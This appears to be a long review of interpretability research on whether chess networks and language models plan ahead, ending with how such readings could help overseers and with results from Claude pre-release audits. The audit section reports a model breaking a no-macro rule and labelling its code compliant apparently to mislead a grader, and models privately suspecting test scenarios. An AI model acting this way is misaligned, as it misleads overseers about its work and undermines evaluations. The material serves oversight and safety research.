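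How much a future move mattered depended on where the preceding moves landed. The effect was strongest when the opponent captured the player's piece and the player then moved to a different square, as in the knight sacrifice. It was weaker when the three moves landed on different squares, and weakest when the player's next move landed where the opponent had just moved. This order held for moves one to three and three to five, and less clearly for moves five to seven. Leela therefore seems to use some of the same mechanisms at different stages of a line. For example, the head L12H12 carries information from the fifth move to the first in some puzzles, and from the seventh to the first in a few. It matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, matters more in other lines.

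Probes predicted the destination squares of the opponent's moves with high accuracy, but patching those squares never had much direct effect. Leela may use the information in a form that patching a single square doesn't disturb, or it may hardly use it at all.

Cruz also asked whether Leela considers more than one line. This required puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and gave a fairly high probability to one continuation after each. Only 609 of about four million Lichess puzzles qualified. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other. This would happen if the network was comparing the two lines and the patch disrupted one of them. But the effects were small, and some groups contained only a few dozen puzzles.

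A decoded future move may therefore belong to a line that Leela represents but will not play. Cruz noticed that the attention head L12H12 kept linking the squares of the winning line even in puzzles where Leela's top choice was a different move. In a position Cruz composed with two ways to force checkmate in two turns, the network played neither, yet the head's largest weights still linked squares from those lines. Cruz cautions that the experiments can't settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

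### Solutions that the output loses

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) investigated cases like this systematically in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. To find out which move the network would choose if it stopped at an earlier layer, they switched off the contribution of every later layer and passed the hidden states to the network's own output stage. This technique, called the logit lens, adds no trained parts, so it can't learn the answer by itself.

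The resulting moves make sense, but they change a lot from layer to layer. In one puzzle that Leela solves with a knight sacrifice, the early layers favour captures, layers 9 and 10 favour a queen check that loses the queen, and layer 12 favours a quiet rook move. The sacrifice's probability then rises to 49% in the next-to-last layer and 88% in the output. The final layer generally improves the network's play. In a tournament between the layers, it had a rating of 2268, compared with 1670 for the next-to-last layer.

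In some puzzles, however, the correct first move is the network's top choice at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if Leela gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. In 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles, the line ends in checkmate.

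Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles to test whether look-ahead fails in these positions and the correct move reaches the top at some layer by luck. Patching the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect. They counted look-ahead as present if this effect was larger than 95% of the effects from patching random squares, which was true of 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles they could test this way. A probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

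In one forgotten checkmate, cutting the link in L12H12 between the third and first moves reduced the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%, so the look-ahead was still supporting a move the network was not going to play.

| Average for each puzzle | Solved | Forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Network's estimated chance of winning, before the move | 63.0% | 21.6% |
| Estimated chance of winning, after the correct move | 88.6% | 75.6% |
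| Share of search visits on the correct move | 95.3% | 93.1% |

It seems that look-ahead usually works in these puzzles but something else outweighs it, though this is less certain for any single puzzle. One test used 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first at the next-to-last layer. Cutting the link in L12H12 moved it out of first place in 29.9% of them, and cutting a similar link in another head as well raised this to 44.4%. These figures are lower bounds because information can travel by other routes, but simpler heuristics may have found some of the solutions. The network's estimate of its winning chances before the move is also low in forgotten puzzles, so it is too strong to say that the network has solved them if that means every part of it represents the position as winning.

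### What overrides the solution

Most of the forgotten lines (87.3%) involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that Leela had learned to prefer safe moves in general, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions.

To measure such preferences, they used the formulas with which an older chess engine, Stockfish 8, scores features such as king safety and threats. For each layer, they calculated how much its chosen moves would change a feature on average:

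preference = Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)]

where π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m, and c is the feature's score. In 10,000 positions from ordinary computer games, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

To weaken this preference, they calculated the direction that most increases the weight the network puts on the opponent's threats, and pushed the hidden states the opposite way at the next-to-last layer. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. The edit also recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that they had not used to choose the setting. Pushing in random directions had a much smaller effect.

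This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the override, though the 71.7% may exaggerate its role. Winning moves in puzzles are usually aggressive, so any push towards aggression should help. With the same edit, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved, where there was no earlier solution to uncover. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether the safety features were just proxies for captures, checks and sacrifices, and found that this explained only part of the effect. They do not yet know how the network's weights implement the preference. The final feed-forward layer, which processes each square separately after the last attention step, seems to do much of the overriding, because the network still solves 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles just before it.

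The network's preference for safe moves more likely carried over from positions where it was right than came from being trained to play the wrong move in these puzzles. The researchers ran the search that had produced the training data on each forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the correct move, so training would have taught the solution if these positions had come up.

### Reading the plan correctly and predicting the wrong move

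Suppose an observer decodes "sacrifice the knight, then checkmate with the rook" from the network's hidden states on a forgotten puzzle. The decoding may be accurate, and an intervention may confirm that this line raises the probability of the sacrifice, but the network still plays a quiet move. A plan can therefore influence an action without determining it, and the observer could not have foreseen the quiet move from the successful intervention. Here the plan and the action differ within a single decision, whereas MuZero changes its plans between steps.

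Forgotten puzzles were common among those Sandmann and colleagues selected, with about 37 for every 100 solved ones. The observer could not fix the problem by reading the next-to-last layer, because its top move is correct in only 76.7% of the puzzles that the full network solves. She has to find out how the final layers weigh the plan against everything else.

The outcome also depends on whether Leela plays with its search, which usually recovers the lost move. The table gives the share of forgotten puzzles in which the engine plays the correct first move.

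| Positions searched | Using the final layer's policy | Using the next-to-last layer's policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

A line that the policy network represents but rejects can thus become the engine's move once the engine has time to search. Someone monitoring an agent would be wrong to raise an alarm at every harmful plan in the hidden states, or to dismiss one because the network did not act on it in a test. The network might act on it with more computing time or after a small change to its late layers.

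### When a decoder finds nothing

An earlier attempt to read plans from a chess network found none. The researchers thought a network might represent the positions it is considering in the same format as the current one. If so, a decoder that can reconstruct the current board should also reconstruct those positions when applied to later layers.

They first tried this on the Game of Life, in which fixed rules determine which cells on a grid live or die at each step. A recurrent network learned to predict how many cells would be alive after two to four steps. The researchers trained the decoder on the starting grid, with an extra loss that encouraged realistic grids, and then applied it to the network's later hidden states. The decoded grids matched the real intermediate ones quite well, with average correlations between 0.73 and 0.93 depending on the set-up. But the task was favourable because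 it involved no choice of actions, and because the researchers had also trained the network to count the cells in the starting grid, which encouraged it to use one format throughout.

The researchers then studied an already trained AlphaZero chess model. Its intermediate layers mostly decoded to the current position with apparently random pieces added or missing. A few layers produced legal queen moves, but not consistently. They concluded that either the network was not searching or their method had failed to detect the search. They thought the network might plan in more abstract terms than complete boards.

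The Leela experiments suggest how such a failure could happen. Leela seems to store individual moves on the squares involved, which doesn't require it to construct the whole board that would follow. A decoder trained to reconstruct all 64 squares of that board could therefore produce nothing sensible even while the hidden state at h4 contains the rook move. The AlphaZero model is a different network, so this doesn't show that it was looking ahead, but the decoder's failure is only weak evidence that it wasn't.

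A readout can also fail because it is taken from the wrong layer or tested on the wrong positions. In the knight puzzle, h4 matters in the middle layers and much less near the end, and Cruz's probes for future moves became sharply less accurate in the last layer. If Jenner and colleagues had averaged over ordinary positions instead of difficult puzzles, the effect might have been much harder to see. If Cruz had relied on patching alone, the network would have appeared to ignore the opponent's replies, even though the probes could decode them.

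A negative result would be more informative if the same method had already found a plan in a similar network. Researchers could, for instance, try the board decoder on Leela's knight sacrifice, where patching has located the rook move. If the decoder failed there too, its failure on the AlphaZero model would be almost no evidence about whether that model plans.

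## Planning inside language models

A chess move lands on a definite square, so Jenner and colleagues knew where to look for Leela's plans. A language model instead reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model has no separate dynamics network for an observer to roll forward, so if it predicts how a situation will develop, it must do so in the same layers that handle spelling and grammar.

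A language model's actions are tokens, and it usually has more than 100,000 to choose from. Many token sequences can carry out the same plan. An agent that intends to delete a file might write any of several commands, or first write a sentence explaining what it is about to do. A probe that predicts exact tokens would treat these as different plans, although an observer would consider them the same.

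Language models can also write down part of a plan. The text then becomes input to every later step, so the model doesn't have to keep that part in its hidden states. An observer can read the written part directly but can't assume that it is complete or honest.

Most research has therefore started with small tasks in which people know in advance what a plan would have to contain. In a rhyming couplet, for example, the second line has to end with a word that rhymes with the last word of the first. A model could pick that word before starting the second line and lead up to it, or it could write the line freely and look for a rhyme at the end.

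### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron), which process the information at each position. A transcoder is a separate network that learns to imitate an MLP layer using features that are easier to label than the layer's own units. It receives the layer's input h and computes

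z = f(W_enc·h + b_enc)

predicted output = W_dec·z + b_dec

where f is an activation function and the transcoder learns the W's and b's. As in a sparse autoencoder, z is a long list of features, nearly all of them zero on any given input. But a transcoder also stands in for a step of the computation, so researchers can trace how one feature leads to another.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a transcoder with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model released by Anthropic in October 2024. For each prompt, they kept Claude's own attention patterns and added correction terms for the transcoder's errors. With these held constant, one feature's direct effect on another is its activation multiplied by a fixed weight. An attribution graph shows the features as points and these effects as arrows, leaving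 out the weak ones.

In one prompt, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and Claude answered "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to activate "say Austin". The graph describes the transcoder's version of the computation, so they tested it on Claude itself. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, Claude answered "Sacramento".

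Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because they took the attention patterns as given, their graphs also can't show why the model attended to one word and not another.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

For the rhyming test, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to improvise, by combining rhyme and meaning only when it reached the last word. But when they traced "rabbit" backwards through the graph, important parts of the path led to the newline token between the two lines:

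- features on the word "it" activate features for words that rhyme with it;
- at the newline, these rhyme features activate features for "rabbit" and "habit";
- the "rabbit" features help to activate "say rabbit" features just before the final word.

Claude therefore had candidate endings before it wrote the first word of the line. To test whether it used them, the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added a "green" feature found in another poem. This made "green" a likely final word, although it doesn't rhyme with "grab it". Making the same edit at any other token had no effect. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that across 25 poems in the original study, the injected word appeared in Claude's line 70% of the time.

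A stored rhyme would explain a change in the last word of a line, but to count as a plan, it should also affect the words before it. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this from the experiment. With "rabbit" suppressed, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", without the phrase "like a starving", which prepares the reader for an animal.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have lacked features for the other words, or Claude may not always plan. The team also says it selected examples where its method worked, and outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because Claude's weights are private. Later researchers therefore looked for the same behaviour in open-weight models.

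### Planning and model size

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for saying that a language model plans. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word later, which they call forward planning. The representation must also cause the model to write a context that suits the word, which they call backward planning. Decoding the future word is not enough, because a probe could also predict the later tokens of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, and counting doesn't require a plan.

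The paper's simplest test uses the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" rather than "a", a model must already represent "accountant" before it writes the article. The test was run on five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All five wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, but only the largest did as well with "an". The two smallest always wrote "a".

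The smaller models can fail even when they find the right answer. In a similar test about dogs leaving a group, they often produced the right number but the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog", because they did not use the number early enough to choose the verb.

Hanna and Ameisen found "accountant" features in the circuits, along with features that promote the right article. When they set the planning features to zero, models that had correctly chosen "an" became less likely to do so. Multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely where a model had failed to choose it, including the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither edit had much effect on "a", which the models tend to write anyway.

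An "accountant" feature might directly make "an" more likely because the two words often appear together. The researchers therefore repeated the edits with all the other features frozen, so that only this direct effect remained, and the effects were much weaker. The planning features seem to work largely through the features for articles, as expected if the model were using the noun to choose the article.

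This kind of plan reaches only one word past the next one. To test for longer plans, Hanna and Ameisen had the models complete 985 couplets. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, but it mostly improvised, starting the second line with little sign of a planned ending. Near the end of that line, features marking the approach of a line break made the model attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound.

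At the end of the first line, they then weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so the edited features influenced a word that came much later. Some of the words before it changed too. To test whether these changes made the new rhyme easier to reach, the researchers removed the last word of both the original line and the edited one, then asked the model to complete each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It succeeded about equally often with both, so the changes apparently hadn't helped.

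The 14-billion-parameter model sometimes showed signs of planning short phrases. For example, a "say night" feature could become active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers added such features to unrelated children's stories, larger models built a suitable phrase around the word more often than smaller ones, but only a minority of outputs contained such a phrase.

Such planning may be rare because of ordinary next-token training, which failed to teach planning in Huang and colleagues' path-finding experiments. If the model wrongly predicts "a" during training, it still continues from the correct "an", so the mistake doesn't affect later predictions. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning could create more pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes. Developers commonly train agents with reinforcement learning, so the results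 from couplets might underestimate how much those agents plan.

### Why studies of rhyme disagree

Maar and colleagues used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They recorded hidden states at the end of first lines with different rhymes and calculated

s = 1.5 · (average for the new rhyme − average for the old rhyme)

The researchers then added s to the hidden state at a single token and let the model write the second line. For nearly all the models, the line ended in the new rhyme about as often as an unedited line ended in the original rhyme. Words earlier in the line changed as well. Gemma 2 9B had followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

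To measure backward planning, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second line, then asked each model to finish the remaining text. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance. The middle of the line therefore contains hints about its ending, even in models much smaller than the ones where Hanna and Ameisen saw any sign of planning in poems.

The results differ mainly because the tests were different. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the first line was still in the model's context and the steering continued to push the model towards a particular rhyme, so hints in the second line could add little. Maar and colleagues removed everything except the hints, so even weak hints would have a detectable effect. Their test may also count some improvisation as planning, because a model that ended its line wherever a rhyming word happened to fit would leave similar hints.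 The changes in the middle of steered lines are better evidence that models prepare for a rhyme.

The models seem to prepare for a sound more than a particular word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer between the rhyming words "light" and "night", they could change a word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. They think planning for specific words, such as Claude's "rabbit", may appear only in larger models.

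The place of the edit also matters. All the models responded when Maar and colleagues edited the last word of the first line, but that edit might just make the model behave as if the line had ended differently. It would then change the model's record of what came before, and any plan would form later. An edit at the newline is more convincing evidence of planning, but it worked well only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

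*Where's the Plan?* reports a similar gap between what probes can decode and what models use. Its probes could decode the coming rhyme at the newline in three families of models, more clearly in larger ones. But activation patching showed that only Gemma 3 27B relied on this information, while the other models continued to rely on the earlier rhyming word. An observer using only probes would have found a plan at the newline in all of them, even though most made almost no use of it.

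Jacopin's study of two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, disagreed most sharply. In Gemma, all six methods for changing a rhyme failed, including activation patching and a steering vector much like the one Maar and colleagues used. These methods mostly work on the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Across 20 rhyme groups, steering towards a new group succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. The same procedure worked for facts. A vector for the difference between France and Germany changed the answer from "Paris" to "Berlin" with a probability of 39.3%.

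Jacopin concluded that these models store facts and rhyme plans differently, and that only a transcoder reveals the plans. In one example, injecting a transcoder feature for "around" raised that word's probability from about 0.00000005 to 0.46.

Jacopin's results may differ from Maar and colleagues' for simpler reasons. Jacopin edited the last token before the rhyming word, whereas Maar and colleagues edited the end of the first line, before the model had started to use the rhyme. Jacopin also required the target to become the model's top prediction, while they counted any word with the right rhyme. Both of Jacopin's models were small and had no instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests. Maar and colleagues found the weakest steering in small models of this kind. A July 2026 revision of Jacopin's paper limits the claim to the six methods tested.

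The success with the transcoder is also weak evidence of planning. Jacopin chose features that directly promote particular words and injected them immediately before the model wrote the word, which could work even in a model that never plans. The revised paper mentions later experiments in which the same edit at the newline had no effect in these models.

Jacopin also finds that the models commit early to an answer. In Gemma, rhyming words are among the likely predictions from layer 14 to the output. Adding a contradictory feature in the last few layers did not change the result. In Llama, the words appear briefly and then fade, which may be why it rhymes unreliably. This commitment happens while the model computes a single token, so it is little evidence of how far ahead in the text the model plans. Jacopin acknowledges that it may also be a general property of transformers. But Leela sometimes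 abandons a correct move in its late layers.

### Routes decoded before and after reasoning

Arghal and colleagues used decoders to predict a maze-solving agent's next ten moves from its hidden states, recorded just before and just after the agent reasoned in writing. The table shows how often two of the decoders got the next move right.

| Decoder | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
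| One layer | 45.5% | 50.6% |
| Two layers | 41.5% | 66.5% |

Reasoning made the next few moves easier to decode, but the two-layer decoder did better on sequences of five or more moves when it used hidden states from before the reasoning. Even then, it got only 5.0% of six-move sequences and 3.8% of seven-move sequences completely right. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model first represents the general layout and a rough route, then concentrates on its next action.

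Other decoders support this interpretation. They rebuilt a map of the maze from the hidden states. On mazes of one size, the map had about 75% of the squares right before the reasoning and 60% after it. The maps were imprecise. On average, they placed the agent and its goal within two squares of their real positions, but they often missed walls.

A decoder with access to such a map might compute a route itself. Arghal and colleagues had it predict all ten moves at once to rule out one way this could happen. A decoder that predicted one move at a time could produce a sensible route even if the hidden state contained only the next move. After predicting "right", it could use that answer to continue with "right, right, up", because agents rarely turn back.

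Even a decoder that predicts every move at once could look up the positions of the agent and the goal and work out a path between them. Arghal and colleagues argue that if their decoders were doing this, the largest should have done best, but a four-layer decoder did worse than the two-layer one when applied after the reasoning. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the larger decoder may have overfit the training set of only 3,000 examples.

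After the reasoning, the model was almost certain of its next move, yet the best decoder still got a third of the moves wrong. The decoder used three tokens between the reasoning and the answer. The model may not need to store its decision there, because it can look back at its written reasoning.

The interventions support the same conclusion. When Arghal and colleagues patched those tokens in a single layer, the agent's behaviour did not change. It changed only when they patched all the layers together, at either the tokens describing the maze or the last token before the action. The decoded routes are therefore forecasts, and the researchers have not shown that the agent uses them as plans.

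Decoded maps might also eventually help show whether an agent made a bad move because it misunderstood the situation or because it was pursuing an unwanted goal. On average, 58% of the agent's mistakes would have been good moves if the decoded map had been correct. Some of these matches must be luck, since there are only four possible moves and often more than one is good.

### The Jacobian lens

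*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic, describes the Jacobian lens, a tool that turns a hidden state into a list of words that the state would, on average, make the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. Unlike a probe or decoder, the lens doesn't need labeled examples of what the researcher is looking for.

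To build it, the researchers measured how a small change to the hidden state h_ℓ at layer ℓ affects the final layer. They took this measurement at the same token and at all later ones, across 1,000 samples of text, and averaged the results:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ], for all t′ ≥ t

Here t is the position of the token whose hidden state changes, and t′ is the position where the effect appears. The lens then multiplies a hidden state by J_ℓ and passes the result to the model's normal output stage:

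lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ·h_ℓ))

W_U converts a hidden state into a score for each token, norm rescales the hidden state, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and the output stage uses the first as the score for "rabbit" and the second as the score for "rain". At a middle layer, the state is (0.1, 0.9). The logit lens, which Sandmann and colleagues used on Leela, sends these numbers straight to the output stage and gives "rain". But if the later layers normally swap the two numbers, this state makes the model more likely to output "rabbit". J_ℓ includes the swap and turns the state into (0.9, 0.1), so the Jacobian lens gives "rabbit".

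The averaging is meant to separate what the model is generally ready to output from how it uses that content in a particular prompt. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, it output only the count. In the middle layers, the lens also gave "halfway", "done" and words such as "thoughts". The readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network, and in the last few layers they switch to the next token.

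"J-space" is the researchers' name for the part of the hidden states that the lens can describe. When they suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently but did poorly at complicated reasoning that it did not write out. The model therefore seems to reason partly with representations of things it might say.

To test this more directly, researchers trained a model to state certain ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. They did not train its behaviour in the uninterrupted task, yet that behaviour improved. After the training, words such as "honest" appeared in the lens during the task, and removing those representations undid most of the improvement. Representations of possible future statements were evidently influencing what the model did at the time. Such representations are close to the definition of a plan, although they represent principles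 the model would state if asked rather than actions it is going to take.

The lens also leaves out much of what a plan needs. Its basic version covers only single-token words, and the lens lists words without order or grammar. Because J_ℓ combines effects on the next token with effects on later ones, a high score for "delete" does not show when the model might say it. The score also does not show whether the model intends to delete something, has noticed that someone else did, or has been told not to. To find out, a researcher can swap the strengths of two words in the hidden state, keep everything else the same, and see how the model's behaviour changes.

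### Several futures in one hidden state

Claude's features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the same token, so one hidden state contained two possible endings. A state can contain both because different features can have nearly independent directions. If r is the direction for "rabbit" and b the direction for "habit", the state might include 0.6r + 0.4b, and measuring the state along each direction would recover both candidates.

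The measurement would not show whether the model was choosing between "rabbit" and "habit" or preparing to use both. Suppressing "rabbit" helped to settle this, because Claude then ended the line with "habit" much more often. The measured strengths also do not necessarily correspond to probabilities. The Sokoban agent, for example, could choose a route simply because it had connected first.

Plans with several steps are harder to separate. For example, an agent managing a database might be considering three plans:

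| Plan | First step | Second step | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | copy | delete | 0.4 |
| B | check | copy | 0.3 |
| C | wait | copy | 0.3 |

If the hidden state stores each step separately, "copy" is the strongest option for both the first step, at 0.4, and the second, at 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. An observer who reads off the strongest option at each step gets "copy, copy", which is not one of the plans. She also misses the deletion in plan A, the most likely plan and perhaps the only one that needs attention. She can avoid this error only if the network has features for whole plans or if she finds some other record of which steps belong together.

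A decoder that predicts every step at once has the same weakness because it chooses each move separately. If the maze agent was considering two good routes, the decoder might combine the start of one with the end of the other. Its low accuracy on long sequences may therefore understate how much the hidden states contain. Predicting one step at a time would keep each route consistent, but it would also let the decoder generate the rest of a route itself instead of reading it from the hidden states. Researchers could compare the results of both methods, or have the decoder produce several complete routes.

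### What an overseer would need

The plans that researchers have recovered from language models are much smaller than the ones an overseer would want to read. Suppose an agent spends an afternoon moving a company's customer records to a new system, writing thousands of tokens and running hundreds of commands. Its overseer wants to know whether it will delete the old records before checking the new ones, and whether it would behave differently if nobody were watching.

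| Study | What the researchers recovered | How far ahead | Did editing it change behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | A noun, before its article | The word after next | Yes |
| Lindsey and colleagues | The last word of a line | About seven words | Yes |
| Maar and colleagues | The sound of the last word | One line | Yes |
| Arghal and colleagues | Moves through a maze | Up to ten moves, rarely all correct | Not at the tokens they decoded |

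Newer and larger models may plan further ahead than those in the rhyme studies, which used open models with at most 32 billion parameters and one commercial model from 2024. Planning generally increased with size in these studies. But longer plans would not necessarily be easier to read. The researchers knew where a rhyme had to appear and had a short list of words that could go there. An intention such as "delete the backups if the test fails" includes a condition, and no single word represents it. For cases with no revealing word to start from, Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing the causes of a broader kind of output, such as a refusal or a particular suggestion.

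Existing transcoders may also lack the necessary features. Jacopin searched 2.5 million features from Gemma 2 2B for ones specific to types of computer code. All 1,883 candidates were false positives, so an overseer using that transcoder could follow the agent's planning when it writes rhymes but not when it writes code.

An agent probably doesn't keep a plan for a whole afternoon in its hidden states, since it can write the plan in its reasoning or in a file and reread it later. That text is the obvious place for an overseer to start, but it can be misleading. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers biased models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning to justify it. In such cases, the answer must have influenced the reasoning before the model stated it. An overseer could compare the written plan with readings from the hidden states and investigate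 when they conflict.

A language-model agent acts by writing commands, and software can hold each command until someone has checked it. Short-range readings, such as decoding "delete" seven words early, are therefore of little use to an overseer who can read the complete command before it runs. A reading would be much more useful if it showed why the agent chose a harmless-looking command, or what it planned to do an hour later.

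## Inspection of deployed frontier models

Anthropic has developed a tool that describes a hidden state in ordinary sentences, without the user having to specify what to look for. It might help an overseer see why an agent chose a command. Anthropic's researchers have used it to check Claude models before release, so some of the results concern models that people later used.

### Describing a hidden state in words

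The tool, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduce, has two parts, each made from a copy of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the hidden state h from one layer at one token and writes a description of it, up to about 500 tokens long. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to reproduce h. If its attempt is ĥ and the average hidden state is h̄, the score is

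fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

If hidden states have an average squared distance of 1.0 from h̄ and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.3, the score is 0.7. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to good reconstructions, and the finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description that lets someone rebuild most of a hidden state must contain much of the same information. But the score doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable, because the two parts could develop a private code. In some early experiments, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read passages and described what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They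 later tested for a private code by paraphrasing the finished descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

The summaries are a weak point because Opus 4.5 wrote them without seeing any hidden states. The verbalizer therefore first learned to imitate another model's guesses about what happens inside a language model. This makes it similar to the reporter in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" that gives the answer a human observer would expect. Later training should discourage guesses that don't help rebuild the hidden state, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that some unknown bias remains.

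### Cases from the Claude audits

The table shows four behaviours the team examined. The first comes from a repeat of the earlier rhyming experiment on a newer model. The second and third come from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and the fourth comes from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview.

| What the model did | What the descriptions suggested | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
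| Ended a couplet with "rabbit" | It had the word in mind before starting the line | Editing the description changed the rhyme about half the time |
| Answered an English prompt in Russian | It took the user for a native Russian speaker | The team found faulty training examples that would explain this |
| Ignored a tool's wrong answer | It had already worked out the answer | Attribution graphs gave the same explanation |
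| Broke a rule, then labelled its work as compliant | It meant to mislead a grader | An experiment with a different model and task |

To test the rhyme, the researchers took the description at the newline and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into hidden states, and the researchers added the difference between these states to Claude's own hidden state. In one case, Claude wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Other completions were odd, such as one about a mouse "in a house of a cat", so the edit did not always give Claude a coherent new plan. The edit might also have made the word "mouse" more likely without affecting any plan.

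Another experiment makes that explanation less likely for such edits in general. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the resulting difference at one token of the instructions, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. Random vectors had less effect. The edit changed whether even numbers were described as rewarded or penalised, without supplying a different answer, so it probably affected something Claude used to decide. However, the behaviour itself depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

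The case of the ignored tool shows why the position of a reading matters. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose correct answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Some descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that Claude had noticed the discrepancy as it wrote and had not planned to deceive anyone. The same words before the answer would have been better evidence of a plan.

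The Mythos Preview case comes closest to a readout of harmful intent. Despite instructions not to use macros, the model used one and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". Its written reasoning did not mention a grader. One of the descriptions quoted in The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* calls the variable a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". That description covers the purpose of a single line of code, not a sequence of steps the model was going to take, and the experiment with odd numbers supports the description only indirectly.

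### Signs that a model suspects a test

The audits recovered beliefs more often than plans, and the team looked most closely at the model's belief that it was being tested. In one of Anthropic's simulated scenarios, Claude learns that an engineer intends to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 declined to do so and gave ethical reasons. Its written reasoning did not mention a test, but a description of its hidden state included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

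Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured how common this was by sampling 50 tokens from each response and having another model grade the descriptions. A transcript counted as showing awareness of being tested if any of its 50 descriptions did. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 Claude never mentioned a test in writing. The rate was 16% on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. It was under 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude's website.

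Nobody can directly observe whether Claude suspects a test, so the team checked whether the measure responded to changes that should affect that suspicion. It rose when they steered the hidden states towards awareness of testing and fell when they steered them away. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. These checks justify comparing evaluations, but they don't show that Claude suspected a test on exactly 26% of the programming problems.

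Counting a transcript as aware because of a single flagged description also magnifies errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, about 5% of transcripts with 50 descriptions would be counted as aware by mistake (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The low rate in ordinary conversations suggests that the real error rate is lower. The measure can also miss cases. In the blackmail scenario, it detected awareness less often than Claude expressed it in writing, apparently because the suspicion occupied a small part of a long response. Even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not mention it. A harmful intention that appears briefly in the hidden states could be just as easy to miss.

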